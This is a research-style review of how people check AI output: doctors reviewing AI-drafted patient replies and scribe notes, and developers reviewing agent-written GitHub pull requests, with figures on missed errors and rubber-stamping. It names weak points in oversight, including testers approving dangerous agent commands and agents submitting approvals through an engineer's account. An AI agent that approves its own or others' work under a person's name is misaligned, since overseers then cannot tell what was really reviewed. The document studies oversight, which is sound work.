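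The doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors on average. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and only one caught all four. Five caught the child's ketoacidosis. The parent's message described the symptoms, but to notice the problem, a doctor had to work out a diagnosis from that message instead of judging whether the reply read well.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each flawed draft unedited, according to Medical Economics. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft but left the error in, perhaps only softening the tone or adding a greeting. Someone looking only at the edit rate would have counted these doctors as careful reviewers.

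With 20 doctors and four errors, the 33% is a rough figure. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who wrote their replies from scratch. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors relaxed because most of the drafts were fine. This is plausible, but a doctor who hadn't kept up with the vaccine guidance would have given outdated advice even without an AI draft.

A trial posted in August 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested wrong advice instead of wrong drafts. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the researchers gave six fictitious cases to 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in using AI. The physicians could consult ChatGPT, running the now-old GPT-4o model. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with serious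 errors inserted. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

According to AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, the physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower. The flawed-advice group's first-choice diagnosis was also correct less often, by 18.3 points. If the errors affected only the 70% who asked for advice, those physicians' reasoning scores fell by about 20 points. So neither the training nor the freedom to ignore the chatbot fully protected physicians from its errors.

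AI-Rx attributes the 14 points to "AI exposure", but both groups had the AI, so that can't be right. The gap combines the harm from bad advice with the benefit the other group got from good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment in which accuracy also depended heavily on whether the advice was right. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms beside a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestion was right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

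Those drops are large, but they combine the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. An inexperienced radiologist working alone would presumably have scored between 20% and 80%. If she would have scored 75%, the wrong suggestions caused nearly all of the drop. If she would have scored 30%, she couldn't read these mammograms well on her own, and most of the drop came from losing the help of right suggestions.

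### Comparing the catch rates

The table covers the experiments that measured how often people resisted or corrected a known error. For the mammograms, an error counts as caught only if the radiologist gave the right rating.

| Task | Reviewers | Share of items flawed | Share of errors caught | What the experiment compared them with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing events the aid missed (Skitka) | 40 students | 6% | 59% | Students without the aid (97%) |
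| Resisting the aid's wrong instructions (Skitka) | 40 students | 6% | 35% | Nothing |
| Rating mammograms (Dratsch and colleagues) | 27 radiologists | 30% | 20–46%, by experience | The same radiologists with right suggestions (80–82%) |
| Checking emissions figures (Beck and colleagues) | 2,784 online workers | 57% | 31–82%, by type of error | No group without AI |
| Replying to patients (Biro and colleagues) | 20 doctors | 22% | About 33% | No group without AI |
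| Approving an agent's commands (Anthropic) | 1,053 paid testers | One prompt per session | 13.6% | An automated classifier (89%) |

The most useful comparison is probably within the row for Beck and colleagues, where the same people, with the same pay and error prevalence, caught 82% of one type of error and 31% of another. That gap is about as wide as the spread across the rest of the table. A single figure for how often people catch AI mistakes therefore means little without a description of the errors, because it mostly reflects which errors the experimenters chose to plant.

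Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, though. Anthropic describes its planted commands as clearly dangerous, yet its testers caught a smaller share of them than any other group caught of its planted errors. People can miss an error because they don't know enough to recognise it, as Beck's workers did with the accounting rules, or because they aren't reading, as many of the testers presumably weren't. Training or a better choice of reviewer might help with the accounting rules, but more expertise won't help people who aren't reading.

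The catch rates partly fit the low-prevalence effect. The highest rate comes from the task where most items were flawed, and the lowest from the one with a single bad command among what could be dozens of good ones. But the simulator students caught 59% of the events that their aid missed, although these made up only 6% of the total. Their task was easy in one respect, since they only had to glance at a gauge, and the scoring was generous, since any response counted, even the wrong one. None of these experiments varied prevalence while keeping the task the same, so the table can't show how much of the difference prevalence explains.

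The stakes were low in all of these experiments. No real patient could be harmed if a doctor let the ketoacidosis reply through, and a student who ignored a gauge could not cause a real crash. So differences in stakes are unlikely to explain why the detection rates differ. Higher stakes might raise all the rates, but perhaps not by the same amount, because a tester who feared the consequences could simply read the prompt, while an online worker might still not know the accounting rules.

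The effort needed to correct an error varied more. The doctors had to rewrite part of a message, while a coding tester could refuse with a single action, though a refusal also held up the work. If effort were the main influence, the testers should have caught more errors than the doctors, but they caught far fewer. In the table, only Beck and colleagues varied the effort at random, and this had a small effect compared with the type of error.

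### Would people have missed the errors anyway?

Most of these experiments can't show why a signer missed an error. The reason may not matter to someone who relies on the sign-off, but it matters to a hospital deciding whether its doctors should go back to writing their own replies. The studies by Anthropic, Beck and colleagues, and Biro and colleagues had no group that worked without AI, so they don't show whether automation bias caused the misses. The 44-physician trial and the mammogram experiment show that wrong advice leads to worse answers than right advice, but not how either compares with no advice.

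The simulator experiment did have such a group, and the effect there was large. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals in which participants were less accurate with wrong AI recommendations than without AI. The effect was milder in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, where a language model's lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians, but biased answers greatly reduced that gain. Together, these results make it likely that the AI caused at least some of the misses in the other experiments, but they don't show what share it caused among Biro's doctors.

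An audit of AI drafts can mislead if it doesn't check human work for the same errors. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI-drafted discharge notes that found six omissions, all made by the model rather than planted. Six physicians had written notes by hand for the same cases, and 21 of those 36 notes (58%) left out the same item. Without the handwritten notes, an auditor would have blamed the AI for all six omissions, including ones that a doctor might not have thought worth recording.

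The drafts also contained one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. One error is very little evidence, but it fits the earlier point that a doctor who was present can easily spot a made-up event.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) varied only the stated source of a wrong grade. Each of 1,339 teachers in Greece saw one student's exercise with its five answers already marked right or wrong, along with a recommended grade of 5 out of 10. The recommendation was always three points off, because the exercise had either four right answers, worth 8, or one, worth 2. The researchers randomly told teachers that the recommendation came from a colleague or from an AI grading system, and the teachers then gave their own grade.

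When the recommended grade was too harsh, the average gap between teachers' final grades and the fair grade was 1.4 points if they thought the recommendation came from a colleague and 1.6 points if they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label widened this gap by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the recommended grade was too generous, the gap was 1.9 points with a colleague's name and 1.8 with the AI's, which is not a reliable difference.

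The 22% is a difference in how far the final grades were from the right one, not in how many teachers caught the error. A teacher who raised a 5 to a 7 had fixed most of the error. More strikingly, the average gap under either label was still about half the original error or more, even though the teachers had the correct answers ticked off in front of them. In the harsh case, most of the gap was also there when the recommendation carried a colleague's name, and the AI label added a little to it. The experiment had no teachers who graded without a recommendation, so some of the gap may have nothing to do with deference. A few respondents, for instance, commented that they take illness or learning difficulties into account when they grade.

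The study's explanation is less well supported than its main finding. Goulas and colleagues argue that teachers let harsh AI grades stand because they saw the AI as competent. Yet teachers rated the human grader as more able in both cases, and they gave these ratings only after they had graded. The effects were largest among teachers who were under 51, held higher degrees or were confident with technology. This resembles what Beck and colleagues found about people who like AI, though the differences between groups were uncertain.

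For software engineers, the label may have the opposite effect. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files. Comments in the files attributed certain passages to an AI tool and quoted the prompt. People had in fact written all the code, and each passage carried the label for some reviewers but not for others. The reviewers looked at labelled code for longer. They spent about five seconds more on a six-line passage that usually took 15 seconds, and about 15 seconds more on a complex 25-line passage, an increase of 60%.

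The researchers judged thoroughness by how far the reviewers' eyes jumped between resting points, since short jumps suggest close reading. The label made no difference to the distance, so they found no drop in thoroughness. If automation bias simply meant paying less attention to anything a machine produced, the reviewers should have spent less time on the labelled code.

But the study can't show whether the reviewers caught more errors, because Khojah and colleagues planted faults to make the task realistic and chose not to score whether anyone found them. "Scrutiny" in their title means only attention. Reviewers may have spent part of the extra time comparing the code with the quoted prompt, which 14 of the 32 said they had used. Time is also a poor proxy for catching errors. In the emissions task, the simple correlation between a worker's time and accuracy was close to zero, although slower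 workers did somewhat better once Beck and colleagues adjusted for other factors. The label might also have less effect in a company where agents write most of the code and nearly every passage is labeled.

Some experiments find that people trust AI too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that giving professional radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight. A difference in tasks may explain why radiologists in the mammogram experiment followed wrong suggestions much of the time. They were given a suggested rating, which is a finished answer they could simply accept, whereas a radiologist given a prediction must still weigh it as evidence and reach her own conclusion. A draft is more like the suggested rating.

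People can also underrate an AI and still rely on it. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people responded too weakly to the AI's predictions, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. They also put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. A signer who says she doesn't trust the tool may therefore still check its drafts less when they sound confident.

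## Records of what clinicians change before they sign

Outside experiments, the best records of sign-off come from ambient scribes, programs that listen to a doctor's visit with a patient and draft the note. Health systems can keep both the draft and the signed version, so researchers can see every word the doctor changed, though usually not which words were wrong.

### From recording to signature

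A phone or computer records the visit. Speech recognition software turns the recording into a transcript that labels the speakers, and a language model drafts a note from the transcript, sometimes also using the patient's existing records. The clinician reviews the draft, and the approved version goes into the medical record. O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *For the record* that the speech software can transcribe a word incorrectly, and the language model can invent something or leave out something the transcript contains.

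*AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) describes Abridge, an AI scribe that more than 150 US health systems have deployed. Abridge shows the note next to the transcript on a web page, and a doctor can highlight part of the note to see the passage it came from. The doctor can edit the note but not the transcript. Before the doctor sees the draft, another model corrects or removes claims that the transcript doesn't support. In Abridge's own tests, this model detects 97% of invented statements, but it can't find omissions because it checks only the claims in the note.

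Abridge logs the length of the recording, whether the doctor sent the note to the record, how much of the AI's text she kept, and any star rating she gave it. The hospital network that Aslim and colleagues studied keeps recordings and transcripts for only 30 days, after which nobody can compare the note with what people said. Drafts can last longer. At the University of California, Irvine, the records system preserves draft and final text in its audit trail (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*). But researchers who compare the two texts can't tell whether the doctor checked an unchanged sentence or never read it.

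### The UC Davis pilot

Most studies of these records count either edits or errors. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports both, from a pilot at the University of California, Davis. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians volunteered to use an AI scribe and created 7,545 notes with it. The pilot's organisers asked each physician to rate 20 drafts for errors, but most rated fewer, for a total of 356 drafts.

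The physicians reported omissions in 18% of these drafts, invented information in 11.5%, and real information that the scribe had got wrong or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. Four drafts (1.1%) showed possible bias. The physicians rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if left uncorrected. In 19 drafts (5.3%), at least one error scored 4 or 5. One draft included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, and another wrongly recorded that a patient had diabetes. If the same rate held for all 7,545 notes, about 400 drafts contained an error this serious, though with a sample of 356 the figure could plausibly be from 250 to 600.

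The scribe's vendor supplied the data on edits, and technical problems limited the note-level figures to 960 notes. The median note had 9.0% of its words changed, and physicians left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

The 14.9% can't be read as a rate of rubber-stamping, because some of the unedited notes may have needed no changes. In 68% of the rated drafts, the physician reported no problem that posed more than a negligible risk. There were far more apparently sound drafts than unedited ones, so all 143 unedited notes could have been fine as they were. If physicians instead left notes unedited regardless of quality, seven or eight of the 143 went into the record with a potentially serious error. Taylor reports the ratings and the edits separately, so it's unclear from the pilot which of these is closer to what happened.

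How much clinicians edit a draft is only loosely connected to the errors in it. The ear, nose and throat specialists, though there were only three of them, seem to have heavily rewritten drafts in which they found nothing wrong. All 26 of their rated drafts got full marks for quality, yet they changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the 21 notes with edit data. Family doctors changed a median of 8.3%, although some of their drafts scored as low as 1.8 out of 4.

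The 5.3% error rate has a different problem. The physicians who signed the drafts also rated them, so the rate counts only drafts with errors they noticed. A physician who misses a wrong dose when she signs a note probably won't report it in a survey either. If the physicians noticed only a third of the serious errors, as Biro's doctors did with planted ones, the true share of drafts with a serious error would be about 16%. They probably did better than that, because the survey asked about each type of error and they usually filled it in within hours of the visit.

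### What doctors edit, and why

In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) sorted the edits in 200 notes by 73 clinicians at UC Irvine into 713 units, each made up of the sentence or sentences around a change. A unit could fall under several headings: 40.0% involved tests, procedures or orders, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medication and 25.9% diagnoses. Changes to wording or tone alone were much less common. In one example, a clinician changed the dose of an epilepsy drug from "one pump" to 500 mg.

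This is somewhat reassuring, since it suggests that when clinicians edit, they attend to the parts of a note that affect treatment. But the sample contains only notes that a clinician had edited, so it can't show how many drafts with a wrong dose were signed unchanged. The percentages are shares of edits, so the 27.3% can't be used to work out what share of medication errors the clinicians caught. Guo and colleagues did not check whether the drafts or the changes were correct.

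Clinicians would have made many of the changes even if the draft had been accurate. In a companion study, *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 UC Irvine clinicians, mostly frequent users of the scribe, about why they edit. Twenty-six mentioned making notes more professional or quicker to read, 25 mentioned adding detail that their specialty needs, and 25 mentioned billing, legal protection or matching the wording to the evidence. Only 17 mentioned correcting factual errors.

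Some of those errors were serious, such as a draft that attributed a spouse's transplant to the patient. Other edits protect the doctor, such as replacing a flat denial of lupus with "low suspicion for lupus" in case the patient turns out to have it. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), a larger study of individual phrases, found that when clinicians replaced text, they added hedging more often than they removed it. A doctor might add "likely" because the scribe overstated what she said, or because she doesn't want what she actually said on file.

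Two other studies examined whether the information doctors add was available to the scribe. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) compared transcripts, drafts and final notes for 248 visits to a Melbourne hospital. Doctors made 872 additions, 83% of which contained information already in the transcript. So most additions put back something the scribe had left out, though the doctor may sometimes just have wanted a fuller note.

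Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied 30,000 visits in which clinicians used a commercial scribe. They estimate that more than 45% of edited notes contained at least one change that the model could not have got from its inputs, such as a recent lab result that the doctor knew but that never came up in the conversation. This is compatible with the previous finding, which counts additions rather than notes with at least one such change. An addition of this kind shows that the doctor was thinking about the patient, but she can add a lab result at the end of a note without reading the rest of it.

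Heavy editing may not improve a note. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), physicians in simulated consultations often edited notes from an AI system called g-AMIE, in many cases to shorten them. Independent evaluators found no significant improvement in the quality of care the notes reflected, including the proposed diagnoses and treatment plans.

### Why the figures differ between clinics

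In *KnowBench*, Kang and Zhang (2026) report that clinicians kept 97.99% of the draft text across more than a million signed visits using their company's scribe, Knowtex. This is the highest published figure for text kept, and it looks very different from the other records partly because each one measures something different.

| Record | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Knowtex (Kang and Zhang) | Share of draft text that clinicians kept, ignoring additions and formatting | 98% kept |
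| Hospital network (Aslim and colleagues) | Share of AI text left unaltered, in notes the doctor kept | 80–90% unaltered |
| UC Davis (Taylor) | Words added, deleted or replaced, as a share of the final note | Median of 9% changed |
| UC Irvine (Cho and colleagues) | Number of everyday and clinical terms from a fixed list | 28–29% fewer in the final notes |
| Melbourne (Akhlaghi and colleagues) | Words added and deleted | 18,140 added to drafts of about 44,600 words, and 2,274 deleted |

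The measured amount of editing depends heavily on the definition used. In the Melbourne data, doctors deleted 5% of the draft's words, so by the Knowtex method they kept about 95%. By the UC Davis method, which counts additions, they changed more than a third of the note.

The figures can also leave out drafts that doctors throw away. By the paper's count, doctors in the hospital network kept the AI's note in only 29% of sessions, and the 80–90% figure covers only those sessions. The count may miss cases where doctors copied text into the record by hand. Knowtex does not publish the share of its drafts that clinicians abandon before signing.

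Kang and Zhang acknowledge that an accepted draft is not necessarily correct, and that high retention combined with almost no review time would be a direct sign of rubber-stamping. But they publish the retention without the review times. They also say the company audits signed notes for factual accuracy, but it keeps the results internal. Some of the retained text may be standard wording or material carried over from earlier visits, which a doctor would have little reason to change. Even 2% of a 300-word draft is six words, enough to correct a dose or restore a missing "no".

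Differences between doctors at the same hospital may be more informative than the averages. Of the 207 UC Irvine clinicians for whom Cho and colleagues had enough notes, 28 rewrote drafts heavily, 175 edited moderately, and four made no measurable change in any section. Specialty did not significantly explain the differences. The four may have signed drafts without checking them, but the study counted listed terms, so a doctor who changed only doses could look the same. An auditor with a limited budget could reasonably start with these four clinicians' notes.

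### How many errors there were to find

A low edit rate is worrying if the drafts are poor. In April 2026, Ashok Reddy and colleagues published a study in *Annals of Internal Medicine* comparing notes that 11 AI scribes and 18 human clinicians wrote from recordings of the same five staged primary care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who had written them. The human notes scored higher in every case, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). The gap was largest in a case of low back pain, where the humans averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the scribes 20.3, according to The Hospitalist.

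These scores combine accuracy with qualities such as thoroughness and organisation, so they don't measure how many drafts contained an error. The audio was difficult in places. NEJM Clinician notes that two visits included accented speech, one had background noise, and in another the patient and clinician wore masks. The clinicians were also writing for a study, so they may have taken more care than they would at the end of a long day. O'Kane and colleagues found that AI notes in earlier research often scored well for organisation and thoroughness, and that reviewers often preferred them.

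Studies cited in their review suggest that 1.47% of sentences in AI notes are invented, and that 44% of those inventions could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. If these serious errors were spread evenly, about 12% of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one. At UC Davis, physicians reported invented information with a severity of 4 or 5 in 2.5% of drafts. The comparison is rough because the tools and the definitions of a serious error differ, but the lower rate at UC Davis is what one would expect if signers overlook some of the errors in their own drafts.

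Notes also contained errors before AI scribes. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study of notes that doctors dictated to speech recognition software. Clinically significant errors appeared in 63.6% of the notes before anyone reviewed them and in 7.8% after human review. Review therefore corrected about 88% of the flawed notes, a far better result than in most experiments with planted errors.

Doctors may not do as well with AI drafts. When software mishears dictation, the result is often nonsense, and the doctor knows what she meant because she composed the sentence herself. A scribe's language model selects what to include and writes fluently even when it is wrong. Clinics that use dictation have also often employed transcriptionists to correct the text first, so doctors may not be responsible for all of the improvement. Still, the 7.8% shows that doctors were already signing notes with significant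 errors.

### Do the same doctors check less over time?

Researchers would have to follow the same doctors for months to find out whether they check notes less carefully over time. The UC Davis pilot lasted only two months, and Guo and colleagues did not look for trends in their 200 notes. The study by Aslim and colleagues comes closest to a long-term record, covering 1,868 physicians between May 2024 and November 2025.

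An appendix compares each physician's later months with her first month of access to the scribe. The share of AI text that physicians accepted without editing was 4.0 percentage points higher in months 2–5 and 10.8 points higher in months 6–12. The estimates adjust for the calendar month, so an upgrade that reached everyone at once shouldn't account for the increase. The increase could mean that physicians gradually stopped checking.

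The appendix reports that acceptance among primary care physicians had risen by 30.5 points by months 6–12, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. According to the main text, acceptance reached about 80–85% as soon as physicians got access and then stayed broadly stable. If primary care physicians started at 80%, they would have ended up accepting more than 100% of the text. The adjustment for calendar month complicates this sum, but a more likely explanation is that the calculation includes months before physicians had the scribe and counts their acceptance as zero, as the paper's charts do. In that case, the increase would partly reflect physicians starting to use the tool. The likelihood that they kept an AI note at all also rose, by 11.5 points.

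Even a real increase could have a harmless cause. Some of the clinicians Guo and colleagues interviewed had learned to describe examination findings aloud, or to summarise the plan at the end of a visit, so that the scribe would capture them. Their drafts would then need fewer corrections. Aslim and colleagues also found that the time physicians spent writing notes kept falling after the first three months, which fits with better drafts but also with less reading. The physicians also saw five or six more patients a month, and each visit needs a note.

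No study of deployed scribes appears to have measured whether the same doctors catch fewer errors over time, so the records neither confirm the decline that theory predicts nor count as evidence against it.

UC Davis plans to watch for changes in how many notes physicians edit heavily or not at all, as an early sign that they are becoming less vigilant. A jump in unedited notes would be worth investigating, but it could mean the scribe had improved. To tell the difference, the hospital would have to check a sample of each doctor's signed notes against the recordings every month. Where recordings are kept for only 30 days, it would have to check within that time.

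### Following errors after the signature

In *AI Scribe Safety*, a short letter that presents no new data, Sorin and Klang (2026) propose that researchers follow errors from the visit to the draft, to the signed note, and then into later notes, referrals, orders, patient instructions and AI summaries. At each stage, researchers would check whether the information was complete and correct when someone reused it, whether anyone corrected it, and whether it affected the patient's care.

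Their main reason is that small errors can compound. If a note leaves out a patient's breathlessness, the next clinician may not know the patient mentioned it. If a dose is wrong, the next medication list may repeat it. Doctors already spread errors by copying old notes into new ones, and scribes give them another way to spread. Both Abridge and Knowtex draw on earlier notes when they write a new draft. So if a doctor signs a note that wrongly lists diabetes, the next draft may list it again, and a colleague who checks that draft against the patient's record will find that the two match.

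Sorin and Klang also point out that reviewers can't catch every flaw, especially omissions. Their approach would count the errors that doctors let through, whereas a log of edits contains only what doctors chose to change. Researchers need to start from the recording or transcript, list the errors in the draft, and check which ones are still in the signed note. If they wait for a later clinician to correct something, they will miss most omissions, because that clinician has no way of knowing what the patient said.

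That would give a catch rate for real sign-offs, at least for errors detectable from the transcript. The Melbourne team had the transcript, draft and final note for all 248 visits, but used them to analyse edits and estimate how much typing time the scribe saved.

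## Records of code review and agent approvals

Software projects keep more open records of sign-off than hospitals do. On GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, anyone can see which account approved a change and what reviewers wrote about it. Researchers have collected these records for tens of thousands of pull requests that coding agents wrote. Engineers also approve many smaller actions while an agent is working, and the best figures on these approvals come from Anthropic's data on Claude Code.

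### What the record shows

Every pull request on GitHub has a page with the proposed change, the results of automated tests and any discussion. Reviewers can comment on single lines or submit a review, which they mark as an approval, a request for changes or a comment. For each review, GitHub stores the reviewer's account, the time and the version of the code reviewed. It also stores the account that merged the change. Researchers can use these records to work out whether anyone reviewed a pull request, how much they wrote and how long it took to merge.

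The page for a code change doesn't show whether anyone read the code. A maintainer, one of the people who run the project, can merge the change without commenting, whether they studied it for an hour or didn't read it at all.

Time to merge is an unreliable measure of review. Nobody can read a long change in seconds, but someone may have read it before the pull request was opened. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) found that 28.3% of 33,707 agent pull requests merged within a minute of opening. About 98% of these came from a single agent, OpenAI's Codex. Of Codex's requests, 42.9% merged within a minute, compared with 0.1% of GitHub Copilot's. Differences in how careful users are probably don't explain the whole gap. Codex users may have read the code in Codex's own window and opened a pull request only once they were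 satisfied.

Even an explicit approval may not come from a person. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) describes his own startup, where he is technical lead and runs many Claude Code sessions through his GitHub account. From 3 to 16 October 2026, every change to the main version of the product needed an approval from an account other than its author's. All 263 changes, excluding routine updates by bots, had one. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval was submitted by an agent through Manji's account. He had made some of those decisions himself and left others to the agent, but he kept no record of which were which. GitHub shows all 71 as ordinary approvals by Manji.

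One of the startup's two other engineers told Manji that review agents read the code, run the tests and draft the review. The engineer then checks the agents' findings and decides whether to approve. An engineer who reviews this way is unlikely to catch an error that the agents missed. The same engineer approved two pull requests on condition that someone fix a misleading figure first. GitHub recorded both as unconditional approvals, and both merged without the fix.

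This is one very small company, and nobody knows how common the practice is elsewhere. Where it occurs, public records overstate how much reviewing people do. There is also an error in the other direction, because the records miss code that people read without leaving a record.

### How often people take part

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) analysed 33,596 agent-written pull requests from AIDev, a public dataset that many of these studies use. All came from projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark. Of these requests, 61.4% had no recorded review. Among those with one, people alone reviewed 10.1%, and AI tools reviewed the rest, alone or alongside people.

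Those figures have no human baseline, so it is hard to tell how alarming they are. Duma and colleagues also compared agent-written and human-written requests in the same projects, and that comparison gives a different impression. The table converts their counts into shares of all requests.

| | Agent-written, all projects | Agent-written, shared projects | Human-written, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
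| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviewed by AI only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Reviewed by people and AI | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Reviewed by people only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Any human review | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In the shared projects, people took part in reviewing about 30% of requests, regardless of who wrote the code. The 61.4% figure mostly reflects the other projects, where 74% of agent requests had no recorded review. Some of those projects may belong to a single developer working with an agent, with no one else to review the code. The total also includes requests that nobody merged, and closing a request unread is not sign-off.

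People took part equally often in agent-written and human-written requests, but about 26% of their comments on the agent-written ones were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% on the human-written ones. Duma and colleagues treat these instructions as steering, not evaluation. Their software can't separate the two cleanly, because it looked for an agent's name next to a verb such as "fix" or "run". Telling Copilot to fix a wrong boundary check counts as steering, even though the reviewer must have found the fault first, while a bare "lgtm" ("looks good to me") counts as human review.

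AI review is now common on human-written code too. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* reports that more than one in five code reviews on the site involve an agent. A project can therefore have a review on nearly every pull request even if people read very little of the code.

### Author or reviewer

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) is mainly a study of what practitioners write about review, but it also tracks 2,860 GitHub projects through February 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written pull requests these projects merged had no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the share for human-written pull requests, which had held steady at about 14%.

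Most of the theories predict the opposite. Agents improved a great deal over those months, yet more of their merged work had a recorded human review. But the trend comes from a minority of projects, because the typical project merged almost nothing without review even at the start. A request also counts as reviewed if the only person in the discussion is the developer who set the agent to work, so part of the fall in unreviewed merges may come from developers commenting on their own agents' requests.

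How much independent review agent code gets depends on how one counts that developer. The table shows who took part, averaged over projects. (It gives every project equal weight and includes the early months, so the share with no review is higher than the 12% for February 2026.)

| People in the review | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the developer responsible | 40.1% | 21.5% |
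| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |
| Independent review, if that developer is the author | 25.4% | 48.0% |
| Independent review, if that developer is a reviewer of the agent's code | 65.5% | 48.0% |

If the agent counts as a tool, the developer who used it is the author, so her comments on the code are not independent review, and agent code gets about half as much independent review as human code. If the agent counts as the author, her comments are independent review, and in the same data agent code gets more of it than human code does.

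Neither count is entirely right, because independent review serves several purposes and the developer's review serves only some of them. She didn't write the code, so she may notice a slip that its author would miss. But she wrote the instructions, so if she misunderstood what the customer wanted, the code will probably reflect the same mistake and she will probably approve it. She also wants the task finished, which gives her a reason to approve the code. A second person helps with both problems, and also protects the project against a developer who deliberately asks for something harmful.

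GitHub's rules treat the developer who requests work from its coding agent as the author. Manji notes that this developer's approval doesn't count towards the number a project requires. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) quotes GitHub's documentation as saying that the agent itself "cannot approve or merge a pull request". Since September 2026, however, an approval from Copilot's separate review tool can count. A project could therefore accept Copilot's approval of code that Copilot wrote, but not the approval of the developer who requested it.

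### Whether the same reviewers become more lenient

These figures measure whether anyone reviewed a request, not how carefully. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined how carefully people review by following 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent-written requests between January and July 2025, 11,429 reviews in total. The share of reviews marked as approvals rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. These shares look low beside the 97% for permission prompts because most code reviews are just comments. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79, between the first and last tenth of people's reviews.

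Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than growing but justified trust. They offer three main reasons, and none is conclusive.

They point out that approval of human-written requests fell in the same projects while approval of agent-written ones rose. This makes it unlikely that reviewers were becoming more lenient overall. This pattern would also appear if the agents were getting better, as they probably were in 2025.

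Reviewers whose approval rate rose most also cut back most on comments. Yu and colleagues say this suggests less effort, since a reviewer with justified trust could approve more often and still inspect as closely. Better code could also explain the pattern. Reviewers mostly comment when they find something to fix, so if the code improves, even a reviewer who reads every line will approve more and comment less.

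Finally, approval rose with a reviewer's experience of agent code, even after adjusting for the date. But each reviewer's experience grows over time, and many of these reviewers had done fewer than 20 reviews, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate. Experienced reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent and how to describe them, much as some doctors learned to say their findings aloud for the scribe.

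The fall in change requests could mean that the code improved or that reviewers caught a smaller share of the flaws. Reviewers requested changes in 11.2% of reviews in the first tenth and 5.6% in the last. Suppose they object only to flawed code, 20% of the code is flawed, and they catch 56% of the flaws. They would then object 11.2% of the time. That rate would halve if the share of flawed code fell to 10%, or if reviewers caught only 28% of the flaws. To tell which happened, Yu and colleagues would have needed to know how many defects each reviewer let through, which the dataset doesn't contain.

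The median wait for a review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues suspect that requests spent longer in a queue and reviewers spent less time inspecting them, but the record doesn't show waiting and reading time separately.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), two of whom worked on the first study, returned to the same data three months later in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*. They again found that approval rose, but they describe the effect as small. About half of the reviewers became more approving and more than a quarter became less so. Reviewers' comments did not become shorter, vaguer or more repetitive. Skimming might be expected to produce emptier comments, but a reviewer who approves most requests unread and studies the rest would write fewer comments, still of the usual quality.

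Some evidence points the other way. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. More rounds could mean closer attention, but they could also mean that the code had more problems or that the agent kept misunderstanding what the reviewer wanted.

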